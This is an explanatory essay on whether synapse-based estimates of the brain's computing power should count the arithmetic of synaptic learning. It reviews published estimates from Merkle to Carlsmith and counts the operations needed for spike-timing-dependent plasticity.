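# Should estimates of the brain's computing power count the cost of synaptic learning?

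## What does a synapse-based brain estimate count?

Estimates of the brain's computing power are usually given in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Brains don't do arithmetic on floating point numbers, so these are estimates of how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what the brain does. The most common method is to count the signals that pass between nerve cells each second and assign a number of FLOPs to each signal.

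Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others used such figures to forecast when computer hardware would match the brain. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He concluded that, with the right software, 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts this figure as a human benchmark, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 1e16 and gives the range in the literature as 1e15 to 1e17.

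The basic count in a synapse-based estimate assumes that the connections between nerve cells have fixed strengths. But those strengths change with experience, and a computer would need some arithmetic to calculate the changes. Whether to add that arithmetic to the estimate depends first on what the estimate already includes.

### Neurons, spikes and weights

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. The usual estimate is that the human brain has 86 billion of them, though Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify that number and that anything from 61 to 99 billion is possible. The difference hardly matters for estimates expressed in powers of ten.

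A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long output fibre. The fibre meets other cells at synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release a chemical, which crosses a very thin gap and slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. If enough increases arrive close together, the receiving neuron fires too.

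Most of the estimates count each arrival of a nerve impulse, or spike, at a synapse. Carlsmith calls this event a "spike through synapse". An average neuron has somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so a single firing produces many of these events. Each synapse has a weight, which is how strongly a spike there affects the receiving neuron, and weights differ between synapses. Neuroscientists often treat these weights as the main place where a brain stores what it has learned, so it matters whether a formula lets them change.

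### The formula and its inputs

The basic formula is a product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × average firing rate × FLOPs per spike through synapse

Carlsmith uses a range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Counts remain rough because synapses are too small to see without an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Five years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range, with 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex.

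The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, and several early estimates used averages of about that size. Recordings from living brains mostly show far lower rates, and Zanichelli and colleagues put typical recorded rates at 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. Even these may be too high as averages, because electrodes tend to pick up the cells that fire most. Carlsmith gives most weight to an argument from the energy that spikes use. A 2003 calculation by Lennie found that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy used per spike. By the same calculation, at 1.8 spikes per second the neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The energy argument seems the better guide to an average that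 has to include the quiet cells, although Lennie's figure is for the cortex and applying it to the rest of the brain is an assumption.

The estimate also depends on how many FLOPs each event takes, and the low answer is one. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, notes from talks with a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, explains that the synapse's weight sets the size of the jump in the receiving neuron's voltage, and the computer adds that jump to the existing voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. (Artificial neural networks do multiply, because their units pass on graded numbers, which correspond more closely to a firing rate than to one spike.) Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits of precision would be enough for the addition, compared with 32 for a standard FLOP.

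Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOPs per spike at each synapse. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar, an engineer whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith discusses, allowed 40 FLOPs for modeling that shape. The remaining 60 are a margin for whatever else synapses may be doing. Marblestone was comfortable with the same limits of 1 and 100, and his own best guess was 10 to 100. He would find thousands of FLOPs per spike very strange, partly because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms, each of which is noisy.

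| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOPs per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The total spans a factor of 10,000. Uncertainty about how many events there are and about how much computation each one takes contributes a factor of 100 each.

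AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* also estimates how many synapses transmit a signal each second, in order to compare brains with computers on a communication benchmark. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the result as 1.8e13 to 6.4e14, which falls inside the range in the table. This agreement confirms less than it seems to, because the estimate multiplies 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and Carlsmith consulted the same AI Impacts firing rates when he chose his own. He makes a similar point about the estimates in the older literature, which differ mostly in their inputs and share one method, so they all fail if that method is wrong.

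The formula also leaves out the computation, separate from learning, that determines whether a neuron fires given its inputs. This can take roughly as much computation as the synapses, even though there are thousands of synapses for every neuron, because a simulation may recompute each neuron's state a thousand times a second, while a given synapse receives a spike once a second or less. A simple neuron model by Izhikevich needs 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of how ion channels produce a spike, needs about 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range as for the synapses. The figure could be lower if a program can collect a neuron's inputs over a period of time and then compute its spikes all at once.

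### Where the weights stand still

In the one-FLOP version of the formula, the computer looks up a weight and adds it to a voltage. It never changes the weight, no matter how many spikes the synapse carries. Carlsmith says that up to this point he has treated weights and firing behaviour "as static over time".

Using the firing rate also assumes fixed weights, though less visibly. The formula counts only spikes that arrive, so a silent synapse adds nothing to the estimate. Programmers call this an event-driven update, because the program computes a variable only when a spike arrives. A time-stepped update computes it at every tick of a clock. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and a tick every millisecond, time-stepping means 1e17 to 1e18 synapse updates per second, at least a thousand times the number of spikes. Skipping the ticks without spikes is safe if nothing at the synapse changes during them,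 which is the case when the weight is fixed. A synapse that learns may hold quantities that change between spikes, such as a trace, a decaying number that records how recently a neuron or synapse was active. Carlsmith therefore assumes that silent synapses need no computation only for models whose weights don't change between spikes.

Real synapses are never static for long. Synaptic plasticity is the general name for changes in weights that activity causes, and other lasting properties of neurons change as well. The main kinds are these:

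- Short-term plasticity makes a synapse stronger or weaker for some hundreds of milliseconds up to a few seconds. It is quick enough to act within a single task, and it may have a part in working memory.
- Long-term plasticity covers the changes in weight that last longer than that, in some cases for years. In an early demonstration from 1973, bursts of stimulation lasting between 3 and 15 seconds were enough to set it off.
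- Meta-plasticity is change in the plasticity itself, so that the same activity alters a synapse differently later on.
- Intrinsic plasticity changes the excitability of a whole neuron, for instance its threshold for firing or the number of its ion channels. Where it depends on switching genes on, it cannot be very fast: biologists describe gene transcription within minutes as rapid.
- Synapses also appear and disappear, as do dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit. In adult mice 3 to 5 percent of spines came and went over two weeks. New neurons in adult humans number in the hundreds per day or fewer.

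These vary widely in how often they happen, and some are too rare to matter for the estimate. Suppose the human brain has 1e15 synapses and replaces 5 percent of them every two weeks, as in the mice. That is about 40 million replacements per second. Even at the low firing rate, the same synapses would carry 1e14 spikes per second, so each replacement would have to take over two million FLOPs for replacements to match the total for spikes at one FLOP each. The growth and loss of connections can therefore add very little to the estimate even if they are very important to the brain.

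Slow changes can still require a lot of computation, however. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone distinguishes the speed of the change from the speed of the computation behind it. If both are slow, the synapse needs little computation per millisecond. But some learning rules require the synapse to set a kind of flag whenever spikes arrive, and a later signal such as dopamine determines whether the flag leads to a change in weight. The synapse then has to compute at every spike, even if its weight changes only once an hour.

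### Signaling cost, learning cost and the learning factor

Some fixed terms will keep these things apart. Signaling cost is the compute needed to run the network with its synaptic weights held fixed, and it includes the firing decisions. Learning cost is the extra compute needed to decide on and carry out changes to weights and other lasting properties. The learning factor compares the two:

learning factor = (signaling cost + learning cost) ÷ signaling cost

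A factor of 1 means that learning adds no computation, and a factor of 2 means that it takes as much computation as everything else together. Carlsmith's own accounting has separate terms for learning and for signaling mechanisms outside the standard picture, such as cells other than neurons and chemicals that spread through the tissue.

The factor by which learning multiplies a compute estimate means little without the signaling estimate it applies to. Take 1e14 spikes through synapses per second and suppose, purely for illustration, that learning adds 10 FLOPs to each, or 1e15 FLOP/s in total. If signaling takes only one addition per spike, the factor is 11. If signaling also includes firing decisions, computed with Izhikevich's neuron model, the factor drops to about 1.7. If each spike then takes 100 FLOPs instead of one, the factor is about 1.1.

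Short-term plasticity is also hard to classify. It is a change in weight, so these definitions count it as learning. Yet when Marblestone explains why a spike might need more than one FLOP, he suggests that a synapse could take into account, among other things, its recent pattern of spikes, which is close to a description of short-term plasticity. An estimate of 10 or 100 FLOPs per spike may therefore already include a little learning, and adding a separate learning term risks counting it twice.

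### Three questions about cost

People who ask how much computation a brain requires may mean any of three questions, and the answers may differ widely.

People who use these estimates may want to know how much computation it takes to run a brain with its weights frozen. This is the signaling cost, and it resembles what machine learning calls inference, running a model with fixed weights. A frozen brain could still hold information briefly in patterns of continuing activity, but experience would not change its synapses. It might also need less computation than the formula implies. Marblestone raises the possibility that the brain has so many neurons and synapses because they help it learn, and that a much smaller computation could approximate the result once learning is over.

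They may instead want the computing power needed for a brain that keeps learning while it runs. This is the computing power for signaling plus the computing power for learning. The learning factor is this total divided by the estimate for a frozen brain, with both measured in FLOP/s over the same second of activity.

The computation needed to produce a capable brain is a total, in FLOP, over the whole process that made it. The machine learning equivalent is training, which sets the weights and can take far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 to train, a billion times more. Most of that difference comes from running the system over and over during training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself. The billionfold difference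 is therefore not the learning factor, which is only how many times more computation each moment takes when the weights can change.

Brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a particular brain in software, would produce the synaptic weights differently, by setting them from measurements of the original brain rather than repeating the lifetime of learning that shaped it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore distinguish running an emulation from fitting it to data, and they estimate the computing power needed only for running it. The model's builder must still decide whether the emulated brain can learn, because the synapse models in use range from static weights to rules that strengthen or weaken a connection according to its history of spikes.

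## How have published estimates budgeted for learning?

Most authors who estimate the brain's computing power decide whether to count learning without discussing it. Carlsmith lists nine estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, that count spikes through synapses and assign each spike a fixed amount of computation. For example, in 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 1e16 synapse operations per second. In 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at every synapse and 5 bits per signal, and gave the result as 1e17 operations per second. Neither calculation includes any computation for changing the synapses.

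An estimate can allow many calculations per spike without including any for learning. Ray Kurzweil's upper estimate from 2005 has 1,000 calculations per spike to capture interactions within dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. AI Impacts arrived at about 500 FLOPs per signal by comparing communication speed with FLOP/s in a small number of computers. It then applied that ratio to its count of the brain's signals, which gave 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s. Nobody can tell how much of this is for learning, because the ratio comes from computers and isn't broken down by brain process. AI Impacts also notes that it hasn't investigated whether brains and computers have similar ratios.

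### Levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation gives an estimate for each level of detail at which a computer might model the brain. None of the estimates has a separate figure for learning, but the descriptions of the levels show at which level the model starts to include changes in synapses.

The least demanding of these levels is the "analog network population model", at 1e15 FLOP/s, which represents neurons, or groups of them, by their average activity and their connections. The next level, the spiking neural network, is at 1e18 FLOP/s. It adds individual firing and what Sandberg and Bostrom call "dynamical synaptic states", so it's the first level whose description includes synapses that change. The electrophysiology level adds ion channels and currents, and the metabolome level adds the concentrations of chemicals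 inside the cell. AI Impacts gives their figures for these two levels as 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s. Gene expression, which some lasting changes in neurons depend on, appears only at a still finer level.

"Dynamical synaptic states" is a loose description. It fits short-term plasticity, which Sandberg and Bostrom expect to require one to three extra stored variables per synapse, but it's less clear whether it covers long-term plasticity. They don't list long-term plasticity at the spiking level, yet by their own criteria an emulation of a generic human brain must have the full human capacity to learn. John Fiala, who took part in the workshop behind the roadmap, thought that capturing the full contribution of ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and protein changes would probably require modeling the brain at the metabolome level or finer. If learning depends on those details, the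 compute required could be closer to 1e25 than to 1e18. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the necessary detail between the spiking and metabolome levels, although Carlsmith warns that they were probably far from a representative sample.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation could ignore the slow growth of new neurons if it only had to run for a few days and didn't need to consolidate long-term memories. They expected the remodeling of dendrites and synapses to matter for learning but to need little computation compared with neural activity.

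The spiking level adds individual firing as well as changing synapses, so the step from 1e15 to 1e18 FLOP/s doesn't isolate the compute needed for synaptic change. With 1e15 synapses and a tick every millisecond, 1e18 FLOP/s is one FLOP per synapse per tick. This isn't enough to update even two decaying variables, which need at least one multiplication each. Carlsmith points out that the figure seems inconsistent with the rest of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, since 10 FLOPs for each of 1e15 items at every tick would come to 1e19 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's firing rates, even 1e18 FLOP/s allows 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs for each spike arriving at a synapse.

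### Sarpeshkar's ten FLOPs per spike

Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate includes an explicit number for learning. As Carlsmith quotes him, he assumes that each spike through a synapse takes at least 1 FLOP to multiply the spike by the synaptic weight, 40 for the synapse's response over the following 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 for learning. He gives the total as at least 50. With 240 trillion synapses and an average of 5 spikes per second, synapses handle 1.2e15 spikes per second in total. They therefore need about 6e16 FLOP/s, including 1.2e16 for learning.

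He also budgets for firing decisions, apparently at 1,200 FLOPs each time a neuron fires. For 1e11 neurons this is 6e14 FLOP/s, or about 1 percent of the total. The learning factor is about 1.2.

The factor is this small mainly because the estimate includes 40 FLOPs for the synaptic response. If a single addition could replace both the multiplication and the response, the same 10 FLOPs for learning would give a factor of nearly 8. Two experts Carlsmith spoke with thought a model could probably summarise the response fairly easily or leave it out. A reader can therefore accept Sarpeshkar's number for learning without accepting that learning is a small part of the total.

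His firing rate also looks too high under the energy argument that Carlsmith favours. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, learning would take 2.4e14 to 2.4e15 FLOP/s instead of 1.2e16. The 10 FLOPs per spike could be too low, since Sarpeshkar calls synaptic learning "sophisticated" and offers the number only as a minimum.

### Carlsmith's budget and the experts behind it

Carlsmith budgets separately for learning, at less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. Multiplied by his estimate of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second, this gives a range from less than 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The low end can be below one FLOP per spike because many changes at synapses may happen far less often than spikes. The middle of the range, 1 to 10 FLOPs per spike, is enough for the simpler learning rules he considered, and 100 allows for a more elaborate model of the synapse and some margin for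 error.

He based his estimate on the timescales of the changes, existing models of learning, the brain's energy use, and expert opinion. He did not think this evidence settled the question, and he calls the cost of learning one of the largest uncertainties in this method of estimating.

Several of the experts he consulted were sympathetic to 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, but they didn't all allow the same amount for learning. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist, thought it reasonable to budget an order of magnitude of compute for learning on top of roughly one FLOP for the spike itself. Barak Pearlmutter's best guess was that a network that adapts needs twice the compute of one that doesn't. Counting only synapses, these estimates give learning factors of around 10 and 2.

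Both answers fit the same range because the range is in FLOPs per spike and Pearlmutter's guess is a multiplier. Doubling the computation adds 1 FLOP per spike if the starting figure is 1, and 100 if it is 100. Two people can therefore agree that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike and still disagree about whether it's a minor addition or most of the computation.

Other experts were agnostic or open to much higher numbers. Eric Jonas had not heard a convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are considerably more ion channels than synapses, so a budget that counts only synapses could be too low even if it correctly estimates the computation needed to change each synapse.

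These opinions are weaker evidence than they might seem from the number of experts. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 people across all his topics, but he didn't try to find a representative sample, and he thinks it plausible that his selection favoured people who expect lower requirements. Some of those who found the range reasonable were also reasoning from the same models of learning that he counts as separate evidence. Their agreement shows that the range doesn't look absurd to people in the field, but it adds little to the evidence from the models.

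### Does learning leave the range unchanged?

Carlsmith concludes that learning probably doesn't push the estimate outside the range he already gave for synaptic transmission. His overall range for the brain stays at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Adding his three budgets is a simple check on this.

| Budget, in FLOP/s | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 1e13 | 1e17 |
| Firing decisions | 1e13 | 1e17 |
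| Learning | under 1e13 | 1e17 |
| Sum | 2e13 to 3e13 | 3e17 |
| Learning factor | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 |

The high end is three times the stated maximum. Carlsmith acknowledges this in a note, where he puts the sum at about 3e13 to 3e17, but he considers that misleadingly precise for ranges he calls "made-up and arbitrary". He seems right. Transmission and firing decisions alone add up to 2e17 at the high end, so including learning raises the total by a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

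The learning factor of 1.5 follows from giving three areas equal budgets, and isn't a finding about the brain. Carlsmith explains that he didn't analyse the areas independently and then combine them. He started with one FLOP per spike and noted that 10 to 100 times as much would cover various complications, which is why the three budgets look so alike.

The learning factor can be much larger when the budgets are not all at the same end of their ranges. Suppose 1e15 spikes pass through synapses per second, each spike takes one FLOP to transmit, and firing decisions take 1e13 FLOP/s. If learning takes 100 FLOPs per spike, the total is about 1e17 FLOP/s and the learning factor is about 100. This total is still roughly at the top of Carlsmith's range. So his verdict can be correct even if learning takes up nearly all of the computation, because the range is so wide.

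The compute needed for learning matters more to people who use a single number instead of the range. Carlsmith intends his figure of 1e15 FLOP/s to cover the ability to learn new tasks. At 1e14 spikes per second, in the middle of his range, learning at 100 FLOPs per spike would take 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times that figure. At 1 to 10 FLOPs per spike, it would take 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s, which fits within his figure but leaves nothing for signaling at the upper end.

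This doesn't show that 1e15 is too low, because Carlsmith didn't get it by adding up budgets. He also takes into account reasons why counting every synapse may overstate what a computer needs. For example, groups of neurons may represent information redundantly, and one study he cites suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that exploited this redundancy might need far less computation for signaling. It is less clear that it would save as much on learning, since it would still have to compute how each group's behaviour changes with experience.

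Carlsmith also describes how his learning budget could be too low. The most important possibility is that learning requires updates at every time step. Even one FLOP per synapse per millisecond would match or exceed his entire budget. The budget would also grow if learning multiplied one of the higher estimates for signaling. He doesn't think ignorance about how the brain learns is in itself a reason to expect such numbers. He would be more impressed by evidence that simple learning rules fail in some specific way and that a biologically plausible rule that needs more compute succeeds.

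### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate only the cost of running an emulation, but they seem to expect it to keep learning while it runs. In their overview of the steps involved, they write that an emulation that interacts with an environment has to capture how the brain's structure and function change over time. They are less sure how much detail this requires, and list plasticity rules, hormones and non-neuronal cells among the features that could prove necessary. They also warn that they offer only a brief look at plasticity and at neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons behave. Most current models omit neuromodulation, including signals such as dopamine that some learning rules depend on.

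Sandberg and Bostrom identify memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors as the main limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power. Learning adds to the demand for memory because each synapse has to store more than its weight. They expected short-term plasticity to require at most three extra one-byte variables per synapse, which would take 300 terabytes for 1e14 synapses and 3 petabytes for 1e15. A learning rule could therefore add few FLOPs to an estimate and still make the simulation considerably harder to run.

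The two papers from 2026 that use brain estimates as a benchmark rely on earlier work. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* reuses Carlsmith's figure, including whatever allowance it makes for learning, so adding a separate allowance would count learning twice. The central value in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* is ten times as high, a gap as large as the one between 10 and 100 FLOPs per spike for learning. A comparison between an AI system and a human brain could therefore depend more on the choice of benchmark than on whether learning is counted.

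| Estimate | What it includes | Number for learning | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989), Bostrom (1998) | Spikes through synapses | None | None |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Changing synapses from the spiking network level on | No separate figure; 1e18 FLOP/s for everything at that level | Each level adds more biological detail |
| Sarpeshkar (2010) | Synaptic response, learning and firing decisions | At least 10 of at least 50 FLOPs per spike | Assumed as a minimum |
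| AI Impacts | Signals, converted at a ratio found in computers | No separate figure; about 500 FLOPs per signal for everything | Brains may have a similar ratio |
| Carlsmith | Transmission, firing decisions and learning | Under 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike | Timescales, learning models, energy and expert opinion |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Running an emulation, without fitting it | Depends on the synapse model | The necessary level of detail is unknown |
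| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) | Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s | Whatever his figure allows | Reuses his figure as a benchmark |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) | A central value of 1e16 FLOP/s | No separate figure | Lies within the range in the literature |

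## How many operations does spike-timing-dependent plasticity need?

Carlsmith chose the middle of his learning budget, 1 to 10 FLOPs per spike through a synapse, partly to cover a group of simple learning rules called Hebbian. They are based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. Hebbian rules calculate the change in a synapse's weight from the activity of the two neurons it connects, sometimes together with an outside signal such as reward. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is the version that uses the times of individual spikes, and it is simple enough that its arithmetic operations can be counted by hand.

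### The timing experiments

Hebb's idea implies that the order of spikes matters, since a neuron can only help to cause spikes that come after its own. Markram et al. (1997), in *Regulation of synaptic efficacy by coincidence of postsynaptic APs and EPSPs*, recorded from pairs of connected neurons in the neocortex. (APs are spikes, and EPSPs are the small voltage rises that incoming spikes cause in the receiving neuron.) The synapse became stronger when the sending neuron fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weaker when it fired 10 milliseconds after. Neither order had any effect when the spikes were 100 milliseconds apart.

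That left open what happens between 10 and 100 milliseconds. Bi and Poo measured the whole curve in rat neurons grown in a dish (*Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, 1998). They made the sending neuron fire 60 times, once per second, and made the receiving neuron fire at a fixed interval before or after each spike. They then compared the synapse's strength 20 to 30 minutes later with its strength at the start.

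The synapse became stronger if the receiving neuron fired up to 20 milliseconds after the signal arrived, and weaker if it fired up to 20 milliseconds before. Outside this window, the synapse's strength barely changed. A timing difference of only about 5 milliseconds separated the greatest weakening from the greatest strengthening. In the main experiments, the average gain was 48 percent across 14 connections and the average loss was 18 percent across 12.

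These results come from 60 pairings, so they don't show the effect of a single one. If each pairing multiplied the weight by the same factor, a 48 percent gain would mean about 0.7 percent per pairing. Models usually assume a small change like this at every pairing, and these updates account for most of the computation. A real synapse might instead change only after enough pairings had accumulated. It would then update its weight less often but would need some way to count the pairings.

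### The pair-based rule and its traces

The standard model fits an exponential curve to each side of the window:

Δw = A₊ × exp(−Δt/τ₊) if the receiving neuron fires after the sending neuron

Δw = −A₋ × exp(−|Δt|/τ₋) if it fires before

Here Δw is the change in weight, and Δt is the time between the two spikes. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart. *A Stochastic Approach to STDP* (Wang, Thakur and colleagues, 2016) uses 20 milliseconds for both τ₊ and τ₋. With that value, two spikes 20 milliseconds apart have 37 percent of the maximum effect, and two spikes 100 milliseconds apart have less than 1 percent.

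A modeler also has to decide which spikes form a pair. Korcsak-Gorzo, Linssen and colleagues (2023) describe the main options in *Phenomenological modeling of diverse and heterogeneous synaptic dynamics at natural density*. In nearest-neighbour schemes, a spike pairs only with the closest spikes of the other neuron. In the all-to-all scheme, it pairs with every earlier spike of the other neuron. A trace lets a model use all-to-all pairing without storing and processing a growing list of earlier spikes.

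A trace goes up by 1 whenever its neuron fires and then decays exponentially. Suppose a neuron fired 10 and 30 milliseconds ago and the decay time constant τ is 20 milliseconds. The two spikes contribute 0.61 and 0.22, which gives a trace of 0.83. Over the next 5 milliseconds both contributions shrink by 22 percent, so the program can shrink the total by 22 percent without storing the individual spike times. To pair with only the most recent spike, the program sets the trace to 1 instead of adding 1, as *FSpiNN* (Putra and Shafique, 2020) does.

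With x as the trace of the sending neuron and y as the trace of the receiving neuron, the rule becomes:

When the sending neuron fires: w → w − A₋ × y

When the receiving neuron fires: w → w + A₊ × x

The rule assumes that the effects of different pairs add up. Bi and Poo provide limited evidence on this from three experiments. They used synapses strong enough to make the receiving neuron fire, and forced it to fire 10 milliseconds before each signal arrived, so each signal fell between two spikes. The synapses became 32 percent stronger. Bi and Poo conclude that the later spike dominated and prevented the weakening expected from the earlier one. But adding their average gain and average loss gives 30 percent, so addition fits about as well, and three experiments are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

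### Counting one update

Suppose the sending neuron fires. For each synapse it has onto another neuron, the computer goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies the receiving neuron's stored trace by a decay factor, to bring it up to the present.
2. It multiplies the result by A₋.
3. It subtracts this from the weight.
4. It checks whether the weight has fallen below zero, and if so sets it to zero.

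That makes 4 FLOPs if the check counts as one. This count is generous. Replacing negative numbers with zero is called a ReLU in machine learning, and Carlsmith reports that Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thinks a ReLU takes less computation than a FLOP. A programmer can also remove the second step by having each spike raise the trace by A₋ instead of 1. The computer must also update the sending neuron's trace, with one multiplication and one addition, but it does this once per spike rather than once per synapse.

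When the receiving neuron fires, the computer repeats the four steps for every incoming synapse, but it uses the sending neuron's trace, adds to the weight instead of subtracting, and checks the weight against an upper limit. A neuron typically has thousands of incoming synapses, so a single spike sets off thousands of updates.

The signaling estimate leaves out these updates because it counts a spike only at the synapses it travels to. In a real neuron, the spike also spreads backward into the dendrites, so synapses there can detect that the neuron has fired. A synapse that can learn therefore needs an update whenever the receiving neuron fires, even if the synapse itself carries no spikes.

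If both neurons fire at the same rate, the synapse needs two updates, or 8 FLOPs, for each spike it carries. With unequal rates, it can need far more. For example, if a neuron that fires once every ten seconds connects to one that fires ten times per second, the synapse needs about 100 updates per spike. Across the whole brain, the total number of updates per second is the number of synapses times the sum of the average presynaptic and postsynaptic firing rates, so two updates per spike is still right on average unless neurons that fire often have unusually many incoming synapses compared with outgoing ones.

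### Why the decay costs little

A trace depends only on when its neuron fired, so all of that neuron's synapses can share it. With two traces per neuron, one for each side of the window, there are 2e11 traces for 1e11 neurons, and updating them every millisecond would take 2e14 multiplications per second. If each of 1e14 synapses kept its own two traces, there would be 2e14 traces, and updating them at the same rate would take 2e17 multiplications per second.

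A program can avoid most of even the smaller number. Exponential decay over 300 milliseconds is the same as 300 decays of one millisecond each, and the program can combine these into one multiplication:

exp(−a/τ) × exp(−b/τ) = exp(−(a + b)/τ)

A simulator can store each trace with the time of its last update and compute its current value only when a spike requires it. This works only because a trace changes between its neuron's spikes solely according to how much time has passed. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues confirm that STDP needs no work between spikes.

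Wang and colleagues built a circuit that handles 8,192 synapses in turn and recalculates a decaying value for each one every millisecond until the value reaches zero. This takes up to 8.2 million multiplications per second. Calculating the decay only at spikes would take about 16,000 if each neuron fired once per second. Updating every millisecond suits hardware that gives every synapse a regular time slot, and each multiplication needs little hardware because the circuit stores the decaying value in only 4 bits. A standard FLOP uses 32, so a count in FLOPs may overstate how much hardware the rule requires.

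The count of 4 also leaves out calculating the decay factor. Izhikevich assumed for his neuron models that an exponential takes around ten operations, which would raise the count to 14. But the program can look the factor up in a table instead. With time steps of a millisecond and a τ of 20 milliseconds, about 100 entries cover every interval that has a noticeable effect. Lookups take time and memory that a FLOP count doesn't include, which is one reason measured run times can look quite different.

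### Carlsmith's figure and the more elaborate rules

Carlsmith's estimate for Hebbian rules is "3-5 FLOPs per synaptic update?" (the question mark is his). It comes from a conversation with Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations and often uses a Hebbian rule driven by an error signal. Carlsmith says he hasn't investigated the learning models much himself. Adding up the steps of pair-based STDP, a different Hebbian rule, gives 4 operations, which supports his estimate.

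But the figure of 3 to 5 FLOPs is per update, while his allowance for learning is per spike through a synapse. With two updates per spike, STDP needs 6 to 10 FLOPs. That is near the top of the 1 to 10 FLOPs he allows for simple rules, and close to the 10 that Sarpeshkar assumed as a minimum.

More realistic versions of the rule don't necessarily cost much more. In the basic rule, a given pair of spikes changes a strong synapse by as much as a weak one. Bi and Poo found something different. Synapses became significantly stronger only if they started out fairly weak, and the weakest gained the largest percentage. The percentage lost didn't clearly depend on the starting strength, which means that strong synapses lost more in absolute terms. Putra and Shafique use a common form of the rule that behaves in roughly this way:

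When the sending neuron fires: Δw = −A₋ × y × w^μ

When the receiving neuron fires: Δw = A₊ × x × (w_max − w)^μ

The maximum weight is w_max, and μ sets how much the change depends on the current weight. If μ is 0, the rule is the same as the basic one. If μ is 1, the program needs an extra multiplication when the sending neuron fires, and an extra subtraction and multiplication when the receiving neuron fires. As long as A₊ and A₋ are small, it no longer has to check whether the weight is within its limits, because the changes shrink to zero as the weight approaches those limits. The total per spike rises from 8 FLOPs to 9.

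If μ lies between 0 and 1, the program must calculate a fractional power, which takes about 20 FLOPs if a logarithm and an exponential take 10 each. The total is then about 50 FLOPs per spike. Putra and Shafique set μ to 1 to avoid this calculation.

They also dropped the updates that follow a spike in the sending neuron, leaving only those that follow a spike in the receiving neuron. Their largest network, with 4,900 excitatory neurons, still recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing as accurately as the system they compared it with. This suggests that some tasks don't need the full rule. However, they made several other changes at the same time, one of them meant to make up for accuracy that the simpler rule had lost.

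Triplet rules let a third spike affect the change in a synapse's strength. Pfister and Gerstner proposed one in 2006 because pair-based rules couldn't reproduce the effect of firing frequency (Khacef, Klein and colleagues, 2022, *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity*). In the usual form of the rule, each neuron has additional, slower traces. When the receiving neuron fires, the increase depends on the sending neuron's trace, as before, and also on a slow trace of the receiving neuron's own earlier spikes. This slow trace is the same for all the receiving neuron's incoming synapses, so a program can combine it with the learning rate once and reuse the result. The rule then still needs only 4 FLOPs per synapse, rather than the 7 needed if the program repeats the calculation at every synapse.

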